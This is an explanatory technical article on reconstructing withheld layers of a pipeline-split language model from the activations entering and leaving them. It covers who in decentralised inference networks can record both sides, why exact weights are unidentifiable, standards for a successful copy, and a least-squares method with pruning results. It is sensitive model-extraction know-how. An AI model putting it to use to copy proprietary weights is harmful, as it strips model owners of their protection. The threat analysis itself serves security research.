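# Reconstructing Withheld Neural Network Layers from the Activations on Either Side of Them

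## What an operator between pipeline stages can see

The largest language models do not fit in the memory of an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). One solution is to split a model's long chain of numerical operations across several machines, sometimes owned by strangers. The machines then pass intermediate results to one another, several thousand numbers for every word of text.

This arrangement could let someone steal part of the model. A person who runs most of the pieces, or only carries data between them, but lacks the weights (the learned numbers) of one group of layers in the middle can still record what enters and leaves that group and try to fit a substitute to the recordings. Few experiments test this directly, and most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from research on compressing models and comparing their internal representations.

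### A chain of updates

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of $d$ numbers for each one, called its embedding. The layers then transform this list one after another, keeping its length at $d$. The list at any point is called the token's *hidden state*. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) defines a typical layer as a combination of self-attention (which lets a token draw on earlier tokens), a feed-forward network, normalisation and a residual connection.

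The residual connection matters most here. Because of it, a layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + u_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, $\ell$ numbers the layers, and $u_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The simple sum holds for models that normalise inside the update, as Llama does, but not for BERT or the original transformer, which normalise after the addition. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

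Now let layers $a$ to $b$ be the *withheld block*, the consecutive layers whose weights the operator does not have. The *operator* is whoever runs some of the other layers or relays data between them. Write $X_\text{pre}$ for the hidden states that enter the block and $X_\text{post}$ for those that leave it. Then

$$X_\text{post} - X_\text{pre} = \sum_{\ell=a}^{b} u_\ell$$

An operator with both quantities can subtract to get the left-hand side. This gives the sum of the terms on the right across all eight withheld layers, but the operator cannot determine the individual terms from it.

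The two common ways to split a model across machines are tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism, and only pipeline parallelism sends clean hidden states between a few parties. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the machines, so they must combine partial results after each attention step and each feed-forward step. For a model with $L$ layers, that means about $2L$ exchanges per token, according to *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026). Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a run of whole consecutive layers, called a *pipeline stage*, and data crosses the network only between stages. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that volunteer networks end up with pipelines because home contributors often have 20 to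 500 megabits per second, while tensor parallelism in practice needs machines in the same room or nearly so. Slow connections therefore push decentralised systems towards the design that exposes boundary activations.

Each hidden state is small. One from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and takes 8 KiB at 16-bit precision, and one from a model the size of GPT-3 has 12,288 and takes 24 KiB. For Llama-style models, the serving program vLLM sends the latest update and the running total as two separate tensors, which doubles the traffic. An operator would add the two to get the hidden state as defined above.

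### Who gets both ends

A participant who holds only one stage next to the withheld block produces $X_\text{pre}$ if that stage comes before the block, or receives $X_\text{post}$ if it comes after, but never sees both. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) assumes roughly this arrangement, in which stage $i$ computes $X_i = f_i(X_{i-1})$ and participants communicate only with adjacent stages.

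One-sided access can leak users' prompts. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, reconstructed prompts from intermediate hidden states with over 90% accuracy in two of their three attack settings. This result does not extend to weights, because an operator needs a block's outputs as well as its inputs to fit a replacement.

A participant who sees only the activations after the block can still compute $X_\text{pre}$ if they have the weights of all the layers before it and know the text. Someone who sends the prompts can easily know the text. Luo and colleagues have their adversary host both a client and a server for this reason, and they consider an unlimited query budget consistent with current distributed frameworks.

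A participant who holds both neighbouring stages doesn't need such a trick, since $X_\text{pre}$ is the output of one of their stages and $X_\text{post}$ is the input to the other. Long and colleagues describe a protocol that assigns places at random, so an attacker with a share $p$ of all nodes has a probability of about $p$ of getting any given place. If the draws are independent, the probability of getting two given places is about $p^2$, or one in ten thousand for an attacker with 1% of the nodes. Long and colleagues add that a protocol could confine each participant to a single stage, though someone with two identities could still hold both.

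Some arrangements give one party access to both sides of the withheld block by design. In the one that *RAC* (2026) describes, a user's own device runs the first and last layers and a cloud server runs the middle. The device sends hidden states to the server and receives new ones back, so its owner can see what enters and leaves the missing block on prompts of their own choosing. The owner also has all the other layers. *RAC* is about compressing this traffic, not theft, but it is hard to think of a more convenient position for someone trying to steal the middle layers.

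Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) is an early and much-cited system in which the client can act as a relay between pipeline stages. Volunteers' servers each hold several consecutive layers of a large model, while a user's client holds the embeddings and sends prompts through a chain of servers. In the basic algorithm of the 2023 paper, every server returns its output to the client, which caches it and forwards it to the next server. In the faster variant, servers pass hidden states directly to each other but also send the client a copy. With both algorithms, the client ends up with the hidden states entering and leaving every stage in the chain. It keeps them for fault tolerance, so that when a server drops out, the client can send the cached inputs to a replacement and continue generation. The client needs little hardware, and in Borzunov and colleagues' benchmarks it ran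 on eight processor cores with no GPU.

So Petals creates the relay case by design, but there were no withheld layers to steal, because Borzunov and colleagues served only models that anyone could already download. The layers are on remote machines because users lack the memory to hold them locally.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network in which a central coordinator, the Scheduler, passes hidden states from each segment of the model to the next. The Scheduler also signs these states and writes them to stable storage so that others can audit the computation later. Whoever runs it therefore accumulates boundary data for all segments and all users. The threat model includes a dishonest Scheduler that alters or censors messages, but none of its five adversaries tries to copy the model.

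### What makes a boundary pair usable

The operator has to match raw traffic into *boundary pairs* before using it as training data. A boundary pair is the hidden state entering the block and the hidden state leaving it for the same token, in the same sequence, through the same replica of the block.

The sequence must match as well as the token, because attention makes the hidden state at position $t$ depend on every token up to $t$. The word "bank", for example, has different hidden states after "river" and after "savings". Strictly, the withheld block's input for the five-hundredth token is a list of five hundred vectors. If a replacement block takes only the token's own hidden state, its input does not fully determine the output it has to reproduce.

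Luo and colleagues ran two prompts that differed only in the fourth word, "dog" or "cat", through the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2. They found that the hidden states differed far more at the fourth position than at any later one, and concluded that a token's own identity greatly outweighs the context before it. This gives an attacker some reason to ignore context, but the residual connection carries the token's embedding through the layer, so the state would be expected to resemble its own token. A replacement block has to supply the update added to that embedding, which the experiment does not isolate. The experiment also covers only the first layer, where attention has mixed information between positions only once.

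When a model reads a prompt, the hidden states for all its tokens go through together, so a 2,048-token prompt gives an observer 2,048 pairs at once, though they are far from independent because they come from one text. When the model writes its answer, only the newest token's vector moves between machines, as *Model-Distributed Inference for Large Language Models at the Edge* (2025) explains. Earlier tokens usually don't have to be sent again because each stage keeps what it needs from them in a *key-value cache*. For every past token and every layer in the stage, the cache holds a key vector, which determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value vector, which is what they take from it.

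The withheld stage's cache sits on somebody else's machine, but it isn't really a secret separate from the weights, because its keys and values are a fixed function of the weights and the hidden states that have entered the stage since the sequence began. Petals' recovery procedure relies on this when a replacement server rebuilds a lost cache from the client's stored inputs alone. An operator has the block's complete input only if they have logged $X_\text{pre}$ from the first token, rather than from partway through a conversation.

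The log is also much smaller than the cache. For a model of GPT-3's size and a 2,048-token sequence, Borzunov and colleagues put the cache for all 96 layers at 9.6 GB. A withheld stage of 24 layers would hold a quarter of that, 2.4 GB, while the hidden states entering the stage would take up 48 MiB.

People are most likely to forget the condition that the activations should come from a single replica. Decentralised networks keep several copies of each stage. If the copies have identical weights, mixing them adds only some noise, because different GPUs round differently; VeriLLM has to calibrate tolerance thresholds to allow for it. Petals also introduces rounding when it compresses hidden states before sending them. This halves the bandwidth with no noticeable effect on the generated text, but the rounding might still affect a fitted block. Mixing copies does real damage when the weights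 differ, as they do from step to step while a network is still training, or when a protocol deliberately changes the coordinates at the boundaries over time, as Unextractable Protocol Models do.

Replicas also reduce the data available to an operator who holds both neighbouring stages. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang et al., 2025) assembles a new chain for each client from stages on different replicas. If traffic were spread evenly across $R$ copies of every stage, an operator with one copy on each side of the block would see both sides of one request in $R^2$, or one in sixteen with four copies. Parallax instead picks the fastest path, using latencies that the GPUs publish every second or two. A fast node therefore gets more of the traffic, and a node that under-reported its latency would presumably get even more. A Petals client does not have this problem, because it chooses the chain itself.

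### Two other ways to take a model

Boundary access is easy to confuse with two better-known threats.

In extraction through an API, the attacker has no place in the pipeline and sees only what a paying customer sees. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this access is enough to recover part of a model. The model's final step multiplies a hidden state of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to get scores for a vocabulary of $l$ tokens. Because $h$ is much smaller than $l$, all the score vectors lie in an $h$-dimensional subspace. The attacker collects somewhat more than $h$ of them and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the independent directions in a set of vectors. The singular values drop sharply at about the $h$-th, which reveals the model's width. The same decomposition gives $W$, up to an unknown $h \times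 h$ change of coordinates. For OpenAI's ada and babbage models, recovering the whole matrix cost less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

That is only one matrix, at the end of the model, and none of the transformer layers. The operator of a pipeline stage starts from a far better position. Carlini and colleagues explain that older extraction methods fail on language models because they rely on changing a network's input slightly and watching the output move, while a language model behind an API takes tokens, which can't be changed slightly. A withheld stage takes vectors of real numbers, so a client can make these small changes freely. The operator also sees hidden states in the same coordinates that the surviving layers use, with no unknown matrix in between.

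To support fine-tuning, Petals servers also run backpropagation and return gradients with respect to the activations. Carlini and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that gradients are enough to steal a two-layer network almost bit for bit. They also note that the earlier method required a simpler activation function (ReLU) and cannot handle attention, normalisation, low-precision outputs or the size of a language model. A pipeline client can observe more than an API customer, but this does not imply that exact recovery is feasible.

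The other threat is that an attacker collects the true weights and so has no need to fit an approximation. In an open network, the attacker can join, receive a stage, copy it, leave, and rejoin under a new name until they have every stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack. They put its chance of success within $T$ time steps at roughly $(pRT)^S$, where $p$ is the attacker's share of the nodes, $R$ is the number of replicas, and $S$ is the number of stages. With many stages, this chance is small when $T$ is well below $1/(pR)$, but it nears 1 as $T$ approaches $1/(pR)$. With 1% of the nodes and four replicas, that takes about 25 reassignments, which is few for a network that runs for months.

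Reconstruction from boundary pairs becomes relevant when an operator can't collect a stage's weights by hosting it, especially when the owner never lets outsiders host the crucial stage. An operator running the stages on either side can still record the activations that enter and leave it.

### Which networks split models by layer

Parallax is the clearest recent deployment. Tong and colleagues used it to run open-source models on volunteers' machines, and Gradient (2025), the company behind both Parallax and VeriLLM, announced Parallax's launch on 6 November 2025. BloomBee, the open-source system of Chen and colleagues, gives each node a contiguous range of layers and compresses the boundary activations losslessly, so an operator who recorded them would get them without added rounding error. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*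 (2025) analyses a Petals-like design in which a central client connects to each server, which is again the relay case.

The "decentralised" platform *PolyLink* (2025) splits large models into sequential shards, but only across devices that belong to the same worker. No hidden state passes from one owner to another, so the platform does not belong on the list.

*An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes layer-by-layer inference across participants who do not trust one another. Unusually among the proposals, it states outright that the framework does not assume intermediate activations are confidential unless some higher layer makes them so. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that standardises internet protocols, and it expired on 3 September 2026. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative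 Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) also considers who sees the activations, but it aims to protect the user's prompt from the cloud.

Long and colleagues are the ones who focus on protecting the weights, and their reason is financial. Training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and contributors cannot recoup that by selling access if any participant can copy the model. Stealing weights gains an operator nothing on networks that serve public models, so the threat begins with the first network that tries to charge for a model nobody may download.

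## What counts as a reconstructed layer

Before anyone can say whether a replacement block works, they have to decide what it must match. There are four reasonable standards, from strict to loose:

1. *Same weights*: every number in the replacement equals the corresponding number in the withheld block.
2. *Same function*: the weights may differ, but the replacement gives the same output for every possible input.
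3. *Same outputs in use*: the outputs agree on the kind of text that people ordinarily send to the model.
4. *Same task performance*: the complete model does its job as well as before, even if it often gives different answers.

The list follows *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which studies attackers who copy image classifiers through a query interface. The paper's names for the four goals are exact, functionally equivalent, fidelity and task accuracy extraction. Its definitions are for whole classifiers, so they need some adapting for a group of layers in the middle of a language model.

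Let $g$ be the withheld block and $\hat g$ the replacement. "Same function" means that $\hat g(X) = g(X)$ for every input $X$. "Same outputs in use" is a probability, which the attacker wants to make as high as possible:

$$\Pr_{X \sim D}\big[\,S(\hat g(X),\, g(X))\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs, and $S$ is a test of whether two outputs are similar enough. Jagielski and colleagues used only one test, whether both models choose the same label. A withheld block produces hidden states, which have no labels, so an operator can instead measure the distance between the original and reconstructed states, or run both through the surviving layers and check whether the model predicts the same next token.

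*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity, which measures how closely a copy's answers match the original model's, from accuracy, which measures how closely they match the true answers. A faithful copy therefore repeats the original's mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of questions. According to Jagielski and colleagues, a thief who wants a working model mainly needs accuracy, while someone who wants to practise attacks on a copy before trying them on the original needs fidelity. An operator who wants to stop paying for a model has the same goal as the thief, so accuracy, the loosest standard, may be all they need.

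### Why boundary pairs can't reveal the exact weights

No quantity of boundary pairs, however clean, can identify the exact weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

A feed-forward layer multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$. Each row of $W_1$, together with the matching column of $W_2$, makes up one hidden neuron. Here is a tiny layer with two neurons and the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero:

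$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron computes $2 - 1 = 1$ and the second computes $2 + 1 = 3$. The layer's update is $1 \cdot (4, 0) + 3 \cdot (1, 2) = (7, 6)$.

Swapping the two neurons means swapping the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$. The update becomes $3 \cdot (1, 2) + 1 \cdot (4, 0)$, which is still $(7, 6)$. The same is true for every other $x$, since the swap only changes the order of a sum. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, state that for any reordering matrix $P$, the weights $PW_1$ and $W_2P^\top$ compute the same function as $W_1$ and $W_2$, as long as any biases move too. Each feed-forward layer of LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 hidden neurons, which allows about $10^{39{,}700}$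 orderings.

Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the update unchanged, at $2 \cdot (2, 0) + 3 \cdot (1, 2) = (7, 6)$. Llama models use a different design called SwiGLU, in which each hidden neuron is the product of a "gate" value and an "up" value. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that scaling the up weights by any factor and the outgoing weights by its inverse leaves the output of this design unchanged too.

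Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of success. The original and swapped versions of the small layer are both perfect, but a layer with the average of their weights outputs $(10, 4)$ for the same input.

Attention has a larger freedom of this kind. An attention head takes a weighted average of the hidden states at earlier positions, with weights $a_j$. It multiplies the average by a value matrix $W_V$ and then by an output matrix $W_O$. Insert any invertible matrix $R$ and its inverse between them:

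$$W_O W_V \sum_j a_j x_j = (W_O R^{-1})(R W_V) \sum_j a_j x_j$$

The head now has different value and output matrices but produces the same output. Only the product $W_O W_V$ affects that output, so *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the individual projection matrices are not uniquely identifiable. For a head with 128 value dimensions, $R$ has 16,384 freely chosen entries. In many recent models, several heads share one value matrix, and *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) notes that those heads must also share $R$.

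An operator can rule out most choices of $R$ by assuming that the owner's training favoured small weights, as most training does. Bento and Seabra explain that this still leaves rotations, which don't change the usual penalty on weight size.

The query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, can be changed in fewer ways without affecting what the layer computes. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates (a method called RoPE), and any change to the matrices has to be compatible with those rotations. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), which is about detecting reused models, constructs a compatible change that leaves attention exactly as it was. Someone who copied the true weights could use the same kinds of changes to disguise them, so a mismatch in weights doesn't rule out copying either.

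In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) credits Sussmann with proving in 1992 that reorderings and sign changes are the only ambiguity in networks with one hidden layer, tanh activations and no redundant neurons. Sweeney's own theorem covers the changes that preserve a transformer's function when applied consistently to its weights. It does not establish that input and output data would determine everything else.

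A copy with the same function but different weights is just as useful for running the model, but it can behave differently in later training. In the scaled version of the small layer above, the gradient for the first neuron's incoming weights halves and the gradient for its outgoing weights doubles, so ordinary gradient descent takes a different path. Rounding can also make equivalent copies perform differently. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B with and without learning rotations that suit low-precision arithmetic. Both versions had a perplexity of 4.08 before rounding. Rounding the weights to four bits raised it to 13.22 for the ordinary version and 5.45 for the rotated one. They measured this on a single 2,048-token stretch of text, so the figures are rough.

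### The surviving layers fix the outer coordinates

This freedom is limited to the inside of the block and does not extend to its output, because the surviving layers depend on each number in $X_\text{post}$ representing the same thing as before.

In the small example, adding the update to $x$ gives a leaving state of $(9, 7)$. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second number from the first and applies ReLU. Its output is 2. If a replacement block outputs the same two numbers in the opposite order, the neuron outputs 0 instead. The next layer then computes the wrong result, even though no information has been lost.

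Rotating the hidden states of many transformers does not change their output, so long as the next component undoes the rotation. *SliceGPT* (2024) explains that this works because RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a hidden state by its overall size, which rotation does not change. The scaling factors that usually come with RMSNorm must first be moved into the neighbouring weights. But the residual connections carry the hidden state through the entire model, and *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must therefore share the same rotation. If the surviving layers stay as they are, the replacement block has to use their coordinates.

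For the same reason, an ordinary transformer can't switch to different coordinates halfway through a withheld block and then switch back. Long and colleagues had to add matrices to the residual connections to make their changing coordinates work.

A component can fail badly in the wrong coordinates. Sweeney took a small add-on that adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then reordered the model's coordinates and flipped some of their signs. Moving the add-on with both the order and the signs correct gave an accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.945 originally. With the order correct but the signs ignored, accuracy was 0.523, about the same as with no add-on. Long and colleagues saw the same problem across a whole model when they combined layers of Llama-3.2-1B that each worked correctly but used mismatched coordinates. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000,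 comparable to that of a model with random weights.

An operator with boundary pairs avoids this problem with almost no extra work, because a replacement block that fits the recorded $X_\text{post}$ well will automatically use the right coordinates. This is the main difference from comparing two independently trained networks. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes image networks trained several times from scratch. Their internal representations kept roughly the same distances between examples but placed them at different coordinates, so parts from different training runs were incompatible. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that joining halves of such networks from different runs produces incorrect image reconstructions. Describing each image by its similarity to a set of reference images, rather than by raw coordinates,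 cut the error by a factor of 5 to 35. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) found that no single type of transformation, such as rotation, accounted for the differences between training runs in every setting.

So the operator avoids some of the difficulty of joining independent networks. Some of the tools from that research would also mislead the operator. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of transformation, including rotation, that researchers often disregard when they compare representations. A measure that disregards rotation would give a rotated $X_\text{post}$ a perfect score, even though the surviving layers can't use it.

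### A replacement that fails on code

A replacement block that agrees with the original on English prose but fails on computer code doesn't compute the same function. Whether it has the same outputs in use depends on $D$, the mix of inputs. Suppose the two models predict the same token 95% of the time on prose and 40% on code, and the traffic is 90% prose and 10% code. Overall agreement is then 89.5%, which might look acceptable, but a customer who only writes code would get 40% agreement, too low for the replacement to be useful.

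Klabunde and colleagues warn in general terms that agreement on one set of inputs does not imply agreement on others, and that differences tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Jagielski and colleagues measured a more extreme version by training copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing, using the original's answers as training labels. With different random seeds, agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures and 60.2% on random noise. These percentages don't carry over to withheld layers, because noise is much further from clothing than code is from prose, and a label gives an attacker far less information than a hidden state of several thousand numbers. But I expect a gap in the same direction.

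Testing can't settle whether two blocks have the same function. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, even with both sets of weights in hand, checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. They also describe networks that output zero on nearly all inputs. If each input number can take 256 values, a network with 30 hidden neurons can give non-zero outputs on only about one input in $10^{24}$. These are artificial worst cases, and an operator doesn't need to worry much about them. Most lists of 4,096 numbers never occur as hidden states for any text, so a replacement can be wrong on them without anyone noticing. An operator mainly needs to test the replacement on every kind of text they plan to use.

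### A replacement that passes exams but writes badly

With the replacement block, the model can score well on multiple-choice tests but still predict text badly, because a multiple-choice test only requires the right answer to score higher than a few wrong ones. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05 for every token, perplexity rises from 2 to 20, but the model can still pass the test if it gives the wrong answers even lower probabilities.

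Such a replacement meets the "same task performance" standard if the task is answering exam questions, but not if the task is writing, where the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. In Bento and Seabra's small test, by contrast, rotation improved LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity but not its multiple-choice accuracy. Anyone who claims to have reconstructed a layer should therefore name the text and tasks they tested it on.

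### What the defender has lost

The four standards describe the copy, but an owner who sells access also cares about what the copy cost. If stealing a model takes as much computing as training one, the thief might as well train their own. Long and colleagues capture this with the *excludability ratio*. The name comes from economics, where a good is excludable if its seller can keep out people who don't pay. For an original model $\hat M$ and an attacker's model $M'$, the ratio is

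$$\mathcal{E}_r = \frac{C(M')}{C(\hat M)}, \qquad \text{provided that } |P(M') - P(\hat M)| \le \varepsilon$$

$C$ is the compute needed to obtain a model, measured in arithmetic operations, GPU hours or money. For the attacker, it covers both taking part in the network and any training afterwards. $P$ measures performance, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in $P$ that still counts as equivalent. Long and colleagues give a perplexity difference of 0.5 as an example. A ratio of 1 means the attack saves nothing, and a ratio near 0 means the owner has lost almost all protection.

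They briefly consider an attacker who holds most of a model's layers, keeps them fixed and trains the rest, which is very close to the withheld-block case. They don't estimate how much compute this would take, and call it a fraction $\alpha$ of the original compute. They suggest that a ratio above 0.1 would probably put an attack out of reach for individuals and small coalitions, but whether it does depends on the size of the model. For a training run that cost $100 million, a ratio of 0.1 means $10 million, which is a lot for a volunteer but not for a rival company.

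The ratio also depends heavily on the tolerance. An attack might get within 3 points of the original's perplexity with 1% of the training compute, but need 10% to get within 0.5. Its excludability ratio would be 0.01 or 0.1, depending on which difference is accepted. The same tolerance is more lenient for a better model. Going from a perplexity of 20 to 20.5 raises the average prediction loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 0.025, while going from 5 to 5.5 raises it by about 0.095, nearly four times as much. Long and colleagues partly deal with this by plotting the compute needed to reach a range of perplexities.

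The problem with code arises again in the choice of $P$. If $P$ is perplexity on general web text, a replacement that fails on code could still count as equivalent, and the ratio would understate what a thief who needs a programming assistant would have to spend.

Finally, the definition assumes the best possible attack, but researchers can only measure the attacks they think of. A measured ratio is therefore an upper limit on the true ratio, and it would fall if researchers found a better way to fit the replacement block.

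## Fitting one linear map across the gap

The simplest replacement block is a fixed $d \times d$ matrix that multiplies each entering hidden state, with no attention or nonlinear function. An operator can calculate the best such matrix from boundary pairs with one formula, without training. The matrix undoes most of the damage from losing several layers in some models, but almost none of it in others.

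The evidence comes from layer pruning, in which researchers delete some of a model's layers to make it smaller and faster, then try to repair it. They own the whole model, so they aren't stealing anything, but they repair it using the same data that an operator would record.

### The least-squares solution

Stack the boundary pairs into two tables, $X_\text{pre}$ and $X_\text{post}$, with one row per token and $d$ columns. The goal is a matrix $W$ that makes $X_\text{pre}W$ as close as possible to $X_\text{post}$, measured by the sum of squared errors:

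$$\min_W \; \lVert X_\text{pre} W - X_\text{post} \rVert^2$$

Fitting a replacement to the leaving hidden states in this way is called *layer-wise regression*.

The residual connections carry the entering state straight through the block, so a good $W$ will mostly copy its input. It therefore helps to write $W = I + M$, where the identity matrix $I$ does the copying and $M$ supplies the update. With $\Delta = X_\text{post} - X_\text{pre}$,

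$$X_\text{pre} W - X_\text{post} = X_\text{pre} M - \Delta$$

so the operator can fit $M$ to the update instead. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$X_\text{pre}^\top X_\text{pre}\, M = X_\text{pre}^\top \Delta, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad M = (X_\text{pre}^\top X_\text{pre})^{-1} X_\text{pre}^\top \Delta$$

The inverse exists only if $X_\text{pre}$ contains $d$ linearly independent rows, meaning $d$ hidden states of which none is a weighted sum of the others. Llama-3.1-8B has $d = 4{,}096$, so two prompts of 2,048 tokens could just satisfy this rank condition. More tokens would be better, because with exactly $d$ independent rows, some matrix fits every recorded pair perfectly whatever the block computes, just as a straight line can pass through any two points.

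With fewer independent rows, infinitely many matrices fit equally well, and the usual choice is the smallest. The operator fits the difference, so the smallest $M$ adds nothing in directions the data never covered. The replacement therefore passes those parts of the hidden state through unchanged, whereas the smallest $W$ would erase them.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, and an operator records two tokens:

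| Entering | Leaving | Update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (1, 3) |

Multiplying (1, 0) by $M$ picks out the first row of $M$, which must be (1, 2). Multiplying (1, 1) by $M$ adds the two rows, which must give (1, 3), so the second row is (0, 1):

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = I + M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

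For a new token (0, 1), the fitted map predicts an update of (0, 1). If the block is linear, all of the map's predictions are exactly right, including this one.

If the second recorded token were (2, 0), the operator would have two pairs but would know nothing about the second row of $M$, because (2, 0) is twice (1, 0). A second token of (1, 0.001) would be almost as bad, because the operator would have to divide the difference between the updates by 0.001, and a rounding error of 0.001 would become an error of 1 in $M$.

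The standard remedy is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal, known as a ridge term:

$$(X_\text{pre}^\top X_\text{pre} + \varepsilon I)\, M = X_\text{pre}^\top \Delta$$

This guarantees a solution and shrinks the parts of $M$ that the data barely determines. In the example, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ shrinks the poorly determined second row to about a third of its size and barely changes the first.

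Now add something nonlinear to the block: a neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, turns negative results into zero, and adds three times the result to the second number. It has no effect on (1, 0) or (0, 1), but it changes the update for (1, 1) from (1, 3) to (1, 6). No matrix fits all three tokens any more, and least squares has to compromise:

$$X_\text{pre}^\top X_\text{pre} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_\text{pre}^\top \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 8 \\ 1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

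The predicted updates are (1, 3), (0, 2) and (1, 5), each wrong by 1 in the second number. Recording the same tokens again would not help, because no matrix can represent that neuron.

### The exact case and the approximate one

If the withheld part is a single linear layer, $d$ independent inputs determine every weight, up to rounding. If the layer also adds a constant vector, the operator appends a 1 to each input and needs $d+1$ inputs. Boundary pairs usually can't determine exact weights, but a single linear layer is an exception because it has no hidden neurons to reorder. With two linear layers in a row, the pairs determine only the product of the two matrices. A client who can send arbitrary vectors could read a single layer's matrix one row at a time by sending vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

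A single matrix cannot reproduce whole transformer layers, for three reasons. The feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the same entering state can receive different updates in different sentences. And normalisation divides each hidden state by its overall size, so doubling the state barely changes what a layer computes from it, while a matrix would double the update. More data therefore brings the operator closer to the best linear approximation of the block, which may still differ greatly from the block itself.

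### Ghosted Layers

In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to pruned language models. They ran the intact model on web text from the C4 dataset and recorded the input to the first deleted layer and the input to the first surviving layer after the gap. These are the boundary pairs of a withheld block. They then solved for $M$ with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and replaced the deleted layers with $I + M$. Most experiments used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 65,536 pairs.

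The calculation uses only $X_\text{pre}^\top X_\text{pre}$ and $X_\text{pre}^\top \Delta$, two $d \times d$ matrices that an operator can update as traffic arrives, without storing those pairs. The ridge term did not reduce average accuracy, which was 60.01% with the ridge and 60.00% with a slower method that discards poorly determined directions outright.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the replacement has 16.8 million numbers and stands in for seven layers with about 1.5 billion. Yun and colleagues tested the repaired models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and reading, on which random guessing would average about 36%. The last column below gives the *recovered share*, the part of the lost accuracy that the replacement restores:

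$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{unrepaired}}{\text{intact} - \text{unrepaired}}$$

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Unrepaired | Repaired | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 67.77 | 42.60 | 60.01 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 67.77 | 44.68 | 53.92 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7 of 32 | 63.87 | 48.01 | 57.80 | 62% |
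| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11 of 32 | 63.87 | 46.52 | 52.11 | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 of 32 | 64.11 | 51.51 | 53.82 | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11 of 32 | 64.11 | 49.49 | 51.81 | 16% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 of 32 | 68.29 | 59.84 | 59.95 | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 of 32 | 68.29 | 52.61 | 53.13 | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13 of 40 | 71.22 | 42.71 | 44.80 | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 of 40 | 71.22 | 38.96 | 43.61 | 14% |

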